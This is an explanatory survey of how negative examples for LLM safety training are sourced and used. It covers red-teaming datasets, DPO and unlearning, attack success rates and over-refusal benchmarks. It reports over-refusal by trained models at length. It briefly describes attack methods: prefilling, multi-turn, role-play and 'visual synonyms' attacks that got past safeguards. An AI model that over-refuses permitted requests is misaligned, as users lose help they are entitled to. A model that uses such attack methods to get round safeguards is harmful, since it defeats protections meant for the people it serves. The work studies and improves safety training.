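# Where negative examples in safety training should come from

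## What a negative example is and how training uses it

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, which includes material on fraud, weapons and harassment. Before releasing a model as a chatbot, developers therefore give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Much of this training uses negative examples, which are training items that mark a behaviour as unwanted. Each one is either a harmful request that the model should decline or a harmful answer that training should make less likely.

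Developers can pay people (red-teamers) to attack the model, have other models write the attacks or the bad answers, fill a template with harmful topics, or collect the failures of the target model, the one being trained. The choice may affect how far refusal extends to harms the training data didn't cover, and how often the finished model refuses harmless requests. It also affects whether training focuses on behaviour the model was likely to show.

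The simplest negative example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, which the model learns to reproduce. The request might be "Write an email that gets an elderly customer to hand over her bank password." A developer can also attach two answers to the request, a refusal labelled "chosen" and a phishing email labelled "rejected", and train the model to favour the refusal. Or the developer can keep only the request and the phishing email and train the model to be less likely to produce that email. This last use is called unlearning, a term that also covers methods that disrupt the model's internal representation of the content.

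### Who writes the prompt and who writes the answers

The request and the answers in a training example can come from different sources, and a dataset's reputation can hide this. HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, carries human judgements of which answer is better, but *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the answers. The paper's own experiments keep the same 10,000 prompts and change only who answers, so any difference in the results must come from the answers. In one version, the target model writes several answers, and a reward model (a separate model that scores answers) picks the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the chosen answer and the target model writes the rejected one.

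The good and bad answers can come from different sources too. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, took harmful prompts from existing test sets and safe answers from a model with its safety training intact. To get harmful answers, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on a small set of harmful replies until it complied, then used the copy to answer the remaining prompts. The copy is closely related to the target model, but it writes answers that the target model might seldom write.

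Some training sets contain no bad answers, so "self-generated" can only describe the refusals. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare three methods that use the same prompts, from the SafeChain dataset. The first uses SafeChain's original answers, which came from a 70-billion-parameter model. The second, ThinkSafe, replaces them with answers the target model gives when an added instruction tells it to refuse. Their own method, OPSA, stores no answers and has the model write new ones throughout training. The source of the good answer matters because, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), outside answers can provide strong supervision but may also pull the model away from its native way of responding.

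| Source | As author of the prompt | As author of the bad answer | As author of the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | Hand-typed attacks | Rare; people more often label a model's answer as bad | Hand-written refusals, or a pick between two model answers |
| Other models | Attacks from an attacker model | Answers from a model without safeguards | Refusals from a larger model |
| Templates | Fixed wording with a slot for the harmful topic | None; another source has to supply it | A stock refusal |
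| Target model's own samples | Possible but uncommon | Harmful answers it gives when asked | Its own refusals, with or without an instruction to refuse |

A developer can mix rows freely. For example, an ordinary training set could combine template prompts, the target model's own bad answers, and a larger model's refusals. Calling this set "synthetic data" would leave out important information about where each part came from.

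### How each training method uses the example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. For a request $x$ and a refusal $y$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the refusal, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token after the ones before it. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable. The phishing email appears nowhere in the formula. Its probability may well drop, since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one and the refusal's gain has to come from somewhere, but the formula does not specify from where.

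Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no direct penalty for the bad answer, and Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed in *ORPO* that this can matter. They fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers of HH-RLHF and tracked the probability of the rejected answers, which the model never saw in training. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones. But OPT-350M was still learning to hold a conversation, and two conversational replies resemble each other far more than a refusal resembles a phishing email, so the experiment does not show that training on refusals makes phishing emails more likely.

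Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds that penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss for a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss rests on a ratio, $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which divides the probability of an answer $y$ under the target model by its probability under a reference model:

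$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the target model from before this stage, so $\rho(y_w)$ is the factor by which the refusal's probability has changed since then, and $\rho(y_l)$ is the same factor for the phishing email. The loss depends on the difference between their logarithms, scaled by the constant $\beta$, which in the derivation sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, most strongly for pairs that the model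 currently ranks wrongly.

DPO widens the gap between the two answers, but both can become less likely as it does so. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.405 if training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the phishing email. It falls by the same amount if training halves the probability of the refusal and cuts that of the email to an eighth, in which case the probability lost by both goes to other answers.

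Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a case where the third answer was the harmful one. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had some safety training, write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Because the model already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and DPO then penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most by a measure of the model's internal representations, the refusal rate no longer fell. An answer labelled "rejected" is therefore not necessarily harmful, and simply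 sampling from a model that seldom misbehaves will produce few real negative examples.

Unlearning doesn't need a chosen answer. Zhao and colleagues' version lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. This penalty doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so they add SFT on refusals, plus ordinary helpful examples to preserve the model's other abilities. They tested the combination on Llama-3-8B with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. The original model gave harmful continuations 54.7% of the time. DPO reduced this to 21.0%, SFT on refusals to 7.1%, and SFT on refusals with unlearning to 5.5%. SFT therefore did better than DPO here without penalizing harmful answers, but its training prompts included the openings of harmful answers, and the model learned to break off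 and refuse. None of the three methods helped much against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, with rates between 48.9% and 52.1%, compared with 52.1% for the original model.

In on-policy training, the developer prepares prompts but no answers. The target model answers a prompt, a reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The phishing email becomes a negative example only if the model writes it. OPSA replaces the score with a comparison to a frozen copy of the model whose prompt includes an instruction to refuse. Both models read the same partial answer, and training moves the target model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's.

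*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates two parts of training: sampling from the current model and penalising bad answers. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for language models, does both. DPO on a stored dataset only penalises bad answers. Repeatedly sampling from the model and fine-tuning it on the best answers involves only the sampling, and SFT on a fixed set of good answers does neither. In the paper's experiments, each part helped and combining them helped more, especially when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. The experiments used general instruction-following data, so they are a reason to expect the same result in safety training but don't show it.

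### On-policy and off-policy examples

An answer is on-policy if the current version of the target model produced it during training. If the model writes a phishing email at step 1,000 and the developer uses it for that step's update, the email is on-policy. An email from a human red-teamer, GPT-4o or a model without safeguards is off-policy.

A common case falls between these two and causes most of the confusion. The developer samples answers from the target model once, before training, and stores them. By step 1,000, the target model has changed, so the stored email comes from an earlier version of it. In Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe for DPO, for example, the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the reference model, collects human labels, then trains. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) also samples before training, using a frozen copy of the target model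 to save time. On the smallest model tested, it took about a seventh as long as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that keeps sampling throughout training.

Researchers disagree about whether stored examples that the model wrote itself count as on-policy. Razin and colleagues call their stored pairs on-policy because the model wrote them, but Fu and colleagues call ThinkSafe off-policy because its answers stay fixed while the model changes. The stricter usage is more informative because the model may have since stopped making a stored failure, in which case penalizing it corrects nothing.

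The difference between offline and online training is a matter of degree. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. DPO is fully online if the model is refreshed after every update, ordinary offline DPO if it is never refreshed, and semi-online for anything in between.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

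The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to test prompt $x_i$, $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the prompt aims at, and the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if not. Many of the test prompts are jailbreaks, worded to get a harmful answer from a model that refuses the plain request.

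The rate is informative about refusal generalization, the spread of refusal to harms and phrasings absent from training, only if the test harms are new to the model. HarmBench therefore splits its 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning on the test behaviours or on anything with the same meaning. This is a fairly weak standard of novelty, because a developer may still train on one kind of computer crime and test on another.

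The measured success rate of an attack also depends heavily on the classifier. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators from published work on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models, and the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The older model looked more vulnerable under HarmBench's classifier and the newer one under OpenAI's moderation tool, while a human annotator found little difference between them. The cut-off matters too. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only 5s did. Wang and colleagues count only 5s, on 100 test answers per model. A gap of a few percentage points between papers with different judges therefore means very little. Large differences are more reliable, since all eight evaluators put the stronger of two attacks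 far ahead of the weaker.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The standard test for it, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe questions as contrasts, made with as few changes as possible, so that a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person. With Meta's original standing instructions, Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright, including one about how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, and another 21.6% in part. Röttger and colleagues suspect that such models react more to particular words than to a question's meaning. The test is small, and each question is a single English sentence, so it catches crude over-refusal better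 than subtler kinds.

Neither number means much alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and a model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero. Actual training runs come uncomfortably close to both. Lee and colleagues applied several methods to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and measured harmful answers on a benchmark named StrongREJECT alongside refusals on XSTest's safe questions:

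| Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Safe questions refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.45% | 5.2% |
| Direct refusals, without reasoning | 11.82% | 83.6% |
| SafeChain | 72.84% | 0% |
| ThinkSafe | 33.87% | 6.4% |

Direct refusal produces by far the fewest harmful answers, but the resulting model refuses five in six harmless questions. SafeChain has a perfect over-refusal score, but it left the model more harmful on this benchmark than no training did. *Safety for Whom?* goes further than separate benchmarks by testing both halves of matched harmful and harmless pairs that were not used in training. Averaging the two measures is no substitute for checking each one. Lee and colleagues report a safety average that gives equal weight to three harm benchmarks and XSTest, with lower scores better. Refusing every prompt would score 0 on each harm benchmark and 100 on XSTest. The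 resulting average of 25 would beat every method in their table for this model, including ThinkSafe at 29.65.

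## Human red-teamers and annotators compared with written rules

In 2022 Anthropic paid people to attack its language models and judge the answers, then published the data as HH-RLHF, which developers have since used to train more than 200 models. In an experiment two years later, OpenAI kept the requests fixed and replaced most of the human judgement with written rules. Together, the dataset and the experiment show fairly well what human work contributes to safety training and where it causes problems.

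### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with a model and make it behave badly. The workers picked their own topics, and the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn the worker wrote a prompt, the model wrote two answers, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Having two answers doubled the chances of catching a failure, and the worker's choice produced a labelled pair.

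The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them as successes. Nearly half the attacks targeted one 52-billion-parameter model, whose only safeguard was a set of example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Reviewers later sorted 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating. Attacks about self-harm, child abuse or terrorism were rarer.

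In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the comparisons to train a reward model, then trained the assistant against it with PPO. The harmful answers in the dataset therefore only taught the reward model what to score low. For the PPO training, the researchers took 137,000 human-written prompts from their helpfulness and harmlessness data and added 369,000 generated by a language model given about ten good human examples.

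Many early assistants were evasive and gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues give two reasons. First, a reply like "I can't answer that" scores well on nearly every red-team prompt, and a model only has to recognise a harmful request to produce it. Second, red-teamers chose the more harmful answer, which made each conversation more harmful as it went on. After the opening turn, the data therefore contained almost no examples of a good reply, such as one that explains the objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

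*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit, examined about 4,200 answers that workers had marked as the less harmful of a pair and found that they were mostly poor. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed in some way, such as by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. One person judged each answer, so the exact shares are uncertain, but many of the preferred answers in this dataset are clearly not good.

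Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models (GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) with SFT and DPO, once on the helpfulness half of the data and once on all of it. Adding the red-team half raised refusals of XSTest's unsafe questions from under 2% to between 44% and 63%. Refusals of the safe questions rose from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the counted refusals were probably confused apologies, which the models had also learned from the data. These models are small and weak by current standards, and a stronger model might better distinguish safe questions from unsafe ones.

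### OpenAI's written rules

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's next step, reported that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. It kept the human attacks but replaced the crowdworkers' harm labels with the judgements of a model that followed about ten written principles. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) considered such principles too vague. An instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the definition of harmful to the model, whereas a company may want to specify which requests to refuse and in what tone.

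The experiment used about 6,700 conversations that a moderation model helped select and label. Some ended in a harmful request about erotic content, hate speech, crime or self-harm, and others in a harmless but often borderline request, such as one to classify hateful text. The written policy assigned each request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people in distress, or full help. Because the human-data model and the rule-trained model used the same prompts, the experiment compares sources of answers and judgements but doesn't test whether people write better attacks.

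For the human-data model, Mu and colleagues used annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months. The annotators sampled four answers to each prompt from a helpful-only model, trained without safety data, and rated them from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a refusal, a clean refusal got a 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and an answer with forbidden content got a 1. The annotators also supplied an ideal answer, which they copied from the samples or wrote themselves. The ratings became comparisons for a reward model, and the ideal answers became SFT data.

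For the rule-trained model, the researchers broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, which they call propositions: it contains a short apology, it criticises the user, it complies with at least part of the request. Rules then set out which combinations are ideal, which are tolerable and which are unacceptable. A grader, itself a helpful-only language model, reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Those probabilities, and the probabilities of the combinations, are the features $\phi_i$ in the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

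$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the weights $w_i$ determine how much each feature adds or subtracts.

To set the weights, the researchers needed answers whose ranking they already knew, so they had the helpful-only model write them to order. For a request that called for a refusal, they might ask for one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (a judgemental tone, say, or an abrupt change of subject) and one answer with the forbidden content. Automatic filters checked that each answer had the intended traits and requested another if it didn't. The weights then minimise the average, over all pairs with a better answer $y_a$ and a worse answer $y_b$, of

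$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If a clean refusal scores 2.0 and a judgemental one 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and fitting might make the weight on judgemental language more negative. With only about 20 weights for each type of response, fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. Human labels are used mainly to improve the grader's instructions, for which the researchers marked 518 answers by hand.

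The made-to-order bad answers are off-policy, but they are used only to calibrate the reward. Both models are trained with on-policy reinforcement learning, though the human-data model's reward comes from a model trained on the annotators' ratings.

| Training | Unsafe answers, human evaluation | Harmless requests refused, human evaluation | Unsafe answers, WildChat | Safe questions refused, XSTest |
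|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Human safety data | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

In the human evaluation, members of the research team judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. WildChat is a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Mu and colleagues took 790 prompts from it that their moderation model had flagged as unsafe. The XSTest figures cover 198 of its 250 safe questions. The last two columns rely on the same propositions as the training reward, which may favour the rule-trained model.

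Mu and colleagues summarise the human evaluation with an F1 score, which combines the share of safe answers and the share of harmless requests answered. The rule-trained model scores 97.1 and the human-data model 91.7. But the helpful-only model scores 95.8 even though it gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the WildChat prompts, which suggests that the F1 score is a poor measure of safety. On WildChat, the rule-trained model gave about 20 times as many unsafe answers as the human-data model by the researchers' own measure, and about four times as many according to Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. Compared with the human data, the rules greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal.

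Most of the harmless requests that the human-data model refused were probably borderline. It refused few of XSTest's questions, but the human evaluation added requests from WildChat that the moderation model had flagged and the evaluators judged harmless.

### Why the human data caused over-refusal

The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the human data refused every harmless request in their evaluation. They traced this to the mix of answers that the annotators had rated. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the lower-rated answers, so the dataset contained three times as many refusals marked good as refusals marked bad. The reward model therefore scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its comparisons.

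To correct the imbalance, the researchers replaced a weaker answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. The human-data results in the table come from the model trained after this change, so they show the over-refusal that remained after the worst of the imbalance was gone. The written rules avoid the problem because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the target model produces one, whether or not anyone included an example.

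I think this was a failure of coverage more than of human judgement. The annotators could presumably recognise a needless refusal, but they seldom had one to rate, because their instructions asked for varied answers without saying how many should be refusals. The experiment doesn't rule out that a better-designed human dataset could have closed much of the gap. Developers can also use rules and human data together. In a smaller version of the experiment, Mu and colleagues added the rules to the human-trained reward model, and over-refusals fell by 16% compared with the human data alone.

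The case for rules is stronger on how little human data they need and how easily they can be corrected. When the human data was cut to 518 answers, the number used to tune the grader, the model trained on it did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and over-refusal, although different people had labelled the two sets. Some annotators also favoured replies to self-harm messages that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A developer can fix that in a rule by editing a sentence, but fixing it in human data may mean collecting the labels again. However, rules need a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and weaker graders led to more over-refusal.

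### What people add and what they cost

Rules cover only the harms that their writers thought of, and people sometimes find others. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers 20 topic labels, but they still often chose "Other". The attacks included a small cluster about animal abuse and another seeking misinformation in subtle ways, along with 916 attempts to extract personal information. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes similar surprises. Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's own voice, and that "visual synonyms" could get sexual images past the safeguards of the image generator DALL-E. Probably no one would have written a rule against the voice imitation before hearing it.

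Crowdworkers also miss a great deal. None of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the model would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack absent from the published data. Some workers attacked in areas such as explosives and drug synthesis, where the researchers doubted that they could tell whether the answer was dangerous.

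Much of the data repeats familiar harms. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and paying them per task rewarded speed. Some workers repeatedly asked for an insulting term that starts with a given letter for a given group, changing only the letter and the group. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that institutions in the Global North create most datasets of this kind, largely in English, which can leave harms to other communities unexamined.

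This clustering can affect the finished model. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team half of Anthropic's data than in the helpful half. Chehbouni and colleagues took XSTest's questions about discrimination and varied the group they mentioned. After training on the full data, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms lowered its refusal rate on safe XSTest questions from 33.7% to 23.2%. Pythia's rate hardly changed, so the effect may depend on the model.

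Human labels are also inconsistent. When reviewers re-rated Anthropic's attacks for success, their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.55 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. In Bai and colleagues' data, the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the inconsistency comes from wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports cases in which prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different phrasing received harm ratings 100 points apart.

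Noisy labels can still be useful in bulk. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and their agreement was moderate (0.55). Replacing the dataset's original labels with theirs raised a newly trained classifier's F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding their descriptions of what the user wanted raised it to 0.822. The gains were small, but they came on cases chosen for being hard.

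Finally, human attacks become outdated as models change. Of the roughly 44,000 red-team comparisons in Bai and colleagues' data, 42,000 came from the project's earliest model and 2,000 from a version that used a reward model to filter its answers. The team updated its later assistants about once a week but collected only helpfulness comparisons from them, so the harmlessness data recorded the failures of models the project had since replaced. Using datasets of equal size, Bai and colleagues showed that including fresh comparisons produced an assistant that crowdworkers preferred, but they tested this only for helpfulness. It is still unknown whether fresh attacks would have made the assistant less evasive.

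### How human findings enter training now

At OpenAI, a red-teamer's discovery often leads to a written rule. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a round of testing, staff check whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. The testers' prompts can also seed a larger set. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 generated further prompts from the human ones, and OpenAI used them to build automatic safety tests.

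OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), which covers a new family of voice models, describes human testing that began before any safety training. Internal and external testers worked in several languages and returned for two more rounds as the safeguards improved. OpenAI used their early findings to focus its safety work on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The first round also showed that the model already followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation. By this account, people chose which harms needed training, which is a different task from writing the training examples.

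The card also gives a reason not to rely on written policy alone. OpenAI tested the models on synthetic prompts derived from its policies and on recordings that users had agreed to share. It warns that good results on the synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations run longer, the context is more ambiguous and failures can be subtler.

Human feedback continues on a much larger scale than in the 2022 project. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms over eleven months, for work that included deliberate red-teaming. Automated attackers now outperform people at some of this work. OpenAI reports that its GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. But OpenAI had specified those scenarios in advance,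 so the comparison did not test whether people or GPT-Red would be better at noticing a harm that nobody had listed.

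## Harms generated from a topic template

A developer who knows which harm to train against can use a template to generate tens of thousands of requests. *Safety for Whom?* tried this with political persuasion. The experiment was aimed at products such as a civics tutor, which should explain an election but decline to write propaganda about it. Existing safety classifiers don't make this distinction. The election category of Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, covers only false claims about how elections work. "Harmful" in this experiment therefore means contrary to one product's policy, and some of the forbidden requests are for fairly ordinary political speech, such as an argument that Australia's border force acted maliciously in enforcing the country's 2020 refugee policy.

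### From one topic to 40,000 refusals

The researchers' generator divided politics into subtopics and listed several intents for each. For every intent, it wrote requests in the voices of personas from a list of 10 moderates and 28 radicals of various kinds. It also gave each request a target length, from two words to more than fifteen, because requests otherwise tended to be short. A similarity check rejected near-duplicates.

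The target model, Qwen3-8B, generated the refusals using the ThinkSafe recipe. The researchers added an instruction to refuse to each request, and SFT then taught the model to refuse without the instruction. They kept an answer only if WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, accepted it. The dataset contains no harmful answers.

After four training passes over about 40,000 refusals, the model refused 84.75% of new harmful political requests, up from 9.47%. Unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak) fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although every training request was about politics. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%.

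### Generalization or blanket refusal

Refusing too much also reduces unsafe answers, so the fall to 0.14% would be remarkable generalization of refusal only if the model still answered harmless questions. A better test is whether the broader safety remains when harmless training examples reduce over-refusal. The researchers trained three versions for twelve passes, each with two random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

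| Training | Harmful political requests refused | Unsafe answers, broader benchmarks | Safe questions refused, XSTest | Harmless political questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% | – |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| Refusals, plus harmless prompts answered by the target model | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Refusals, plus harmless prompts answered by another model, plus harmless political questions | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

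In the third row, XSTest refusals are close to their original level, but only about a fifth of the improvement on the broader safety benchmarks remains. Refusal of harmful political requests fell much less. The model had therefore learned something fairly specific about political persuasion, while most of its improvement elsewhere came from refusing too much. The comparison isn't exact, because the refusal-only version also had about 8,000 more refusals to learn from.

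Even the refusal-only model could tell requests apart to some extent. It refused 95.6% of a set of harmful political requests and 63.6% of harmless questions on the same subjects. "Blanket refusal" therefore slightly exaggerates its behavior, but a civics tutor that declined almost two thirds of harmless political questions would be useless.

Safety training can cause over-refusal even without a single-topic template. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama models on their own safe answers to jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, which cover many kinds of harm. Refusal of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 14–22% to 74–94%, and refusal of plain harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%. Training on the same number of plain harmless prompts instead raised refusal of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts by at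 most 10 percentage points. Mixing in one harmless jailbreak-style prompt for every harmful one lowered that refusal rate to 30–72%. The lack of harmless examples is probably a more important cause of over-refusal than the template.

The evidence from the persuasion experiment is narrow. It covers one topic, mainly one model and, for most versions, one random seed. The researchers ran a second seed for the three trained versions in the table, and it changed XSTest refusals by up to 8 percentage points, so the jump to 74% is reliable but small differences between versions are not. The researchers also built a dataset about religion but didn't test it. The political test requests came from the same generator as the training requests or an earlier version of it, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle requests that people write. WildGuard both filtered the refusals used in training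 and counted the refusals in testing, so its mistakes could affect both. The experiment had no comparison run with the same number of human-written prompts, so it can't show whether prompts from a template work better or worse than prompts written by people.

### The coverage gap

Qwen3-8B had one attempt at refusing each of about 40,300 requests. Even with an instruction to refuse, it failed to give an acceptable refusal to 8,009 of them (19.88%), and the standard procedure discards these requests. They may be the hardest cases, since the model complied despite a direct instruction not to. Their absence is easy to miss because the finished dataset contains only successful refusals.

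The size of the gap depends on the topic and the filter. Lee and colleagues discarded only 0.16% of the same model's answers to general harmful prompts, but they removed answers that a classifier judged unsafe. The persuasion experiment removed answers that weren't refusals. A persuasive essay about a politician could easily pass the first filter and fail the second.

The researchers tried two repairs. The first, Escalate, retries each failed request once with the same instruction, then twice with a stronger one. This left only 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal. The second, Graft, attaches a refusal the model gave to a different request. To find refusals generic enough to reuse, the researchers looked for answers that contained a standard refusal phrase and shared few words with their original request. Graft uses less compute and gives every failed request a refusal, but that refusal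 contains nothing about the request it now answers.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) suggests that training on generic refusals can make a model answer fewer safe questions. Kim and Kim split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on different combinations. The model answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions when trained on both parts and 71% when trained on the rationale alone. Its average rate of harmful answers on four jailbreak benchmarks was almost the same (21% with both parts, 20% with the rationale alone). It answered more of the safe questions when the rationales named the requested action (80%) than when they were generic (66%).

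The repetition seems to matter as much as the apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the safe questions. In another test, they added the stock refusal only to training answers for requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" barely changed. But the model answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever word they chose.

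The persuasion results fit this worry only in part. When the harmless training answers came from another model, the Graft version refused 25.2% of XSTest's safe questions and the single-attempt version refused 15.2%. When they came from the target model, the rates were 4.4% and 5.2%. Harmless answers from the target model may therefore cancel the harm that generic refusals do. The Graft version also contained about 8,000 more refusals, and their number, rather than their wording, could explain the 10-point gap in the first comparison.

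Neither repair is clearly better, and the researchers don't rank them. After twelve passes with the same harmless data, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of harmful political requests with Escalate and 79.5% with Graft. The order was reversed for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which refused 54.4% with Escalate and 79.2% with Graft.

Gupta and colleagues offer better evidence on whether hard prompts are worth keeping. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and ranked the prompts by how often the answer was harmful. Then they trained on either the hardest half or a random half of the prompts that had drawn both harmful and safe answers, with harmless prompts mixed in:

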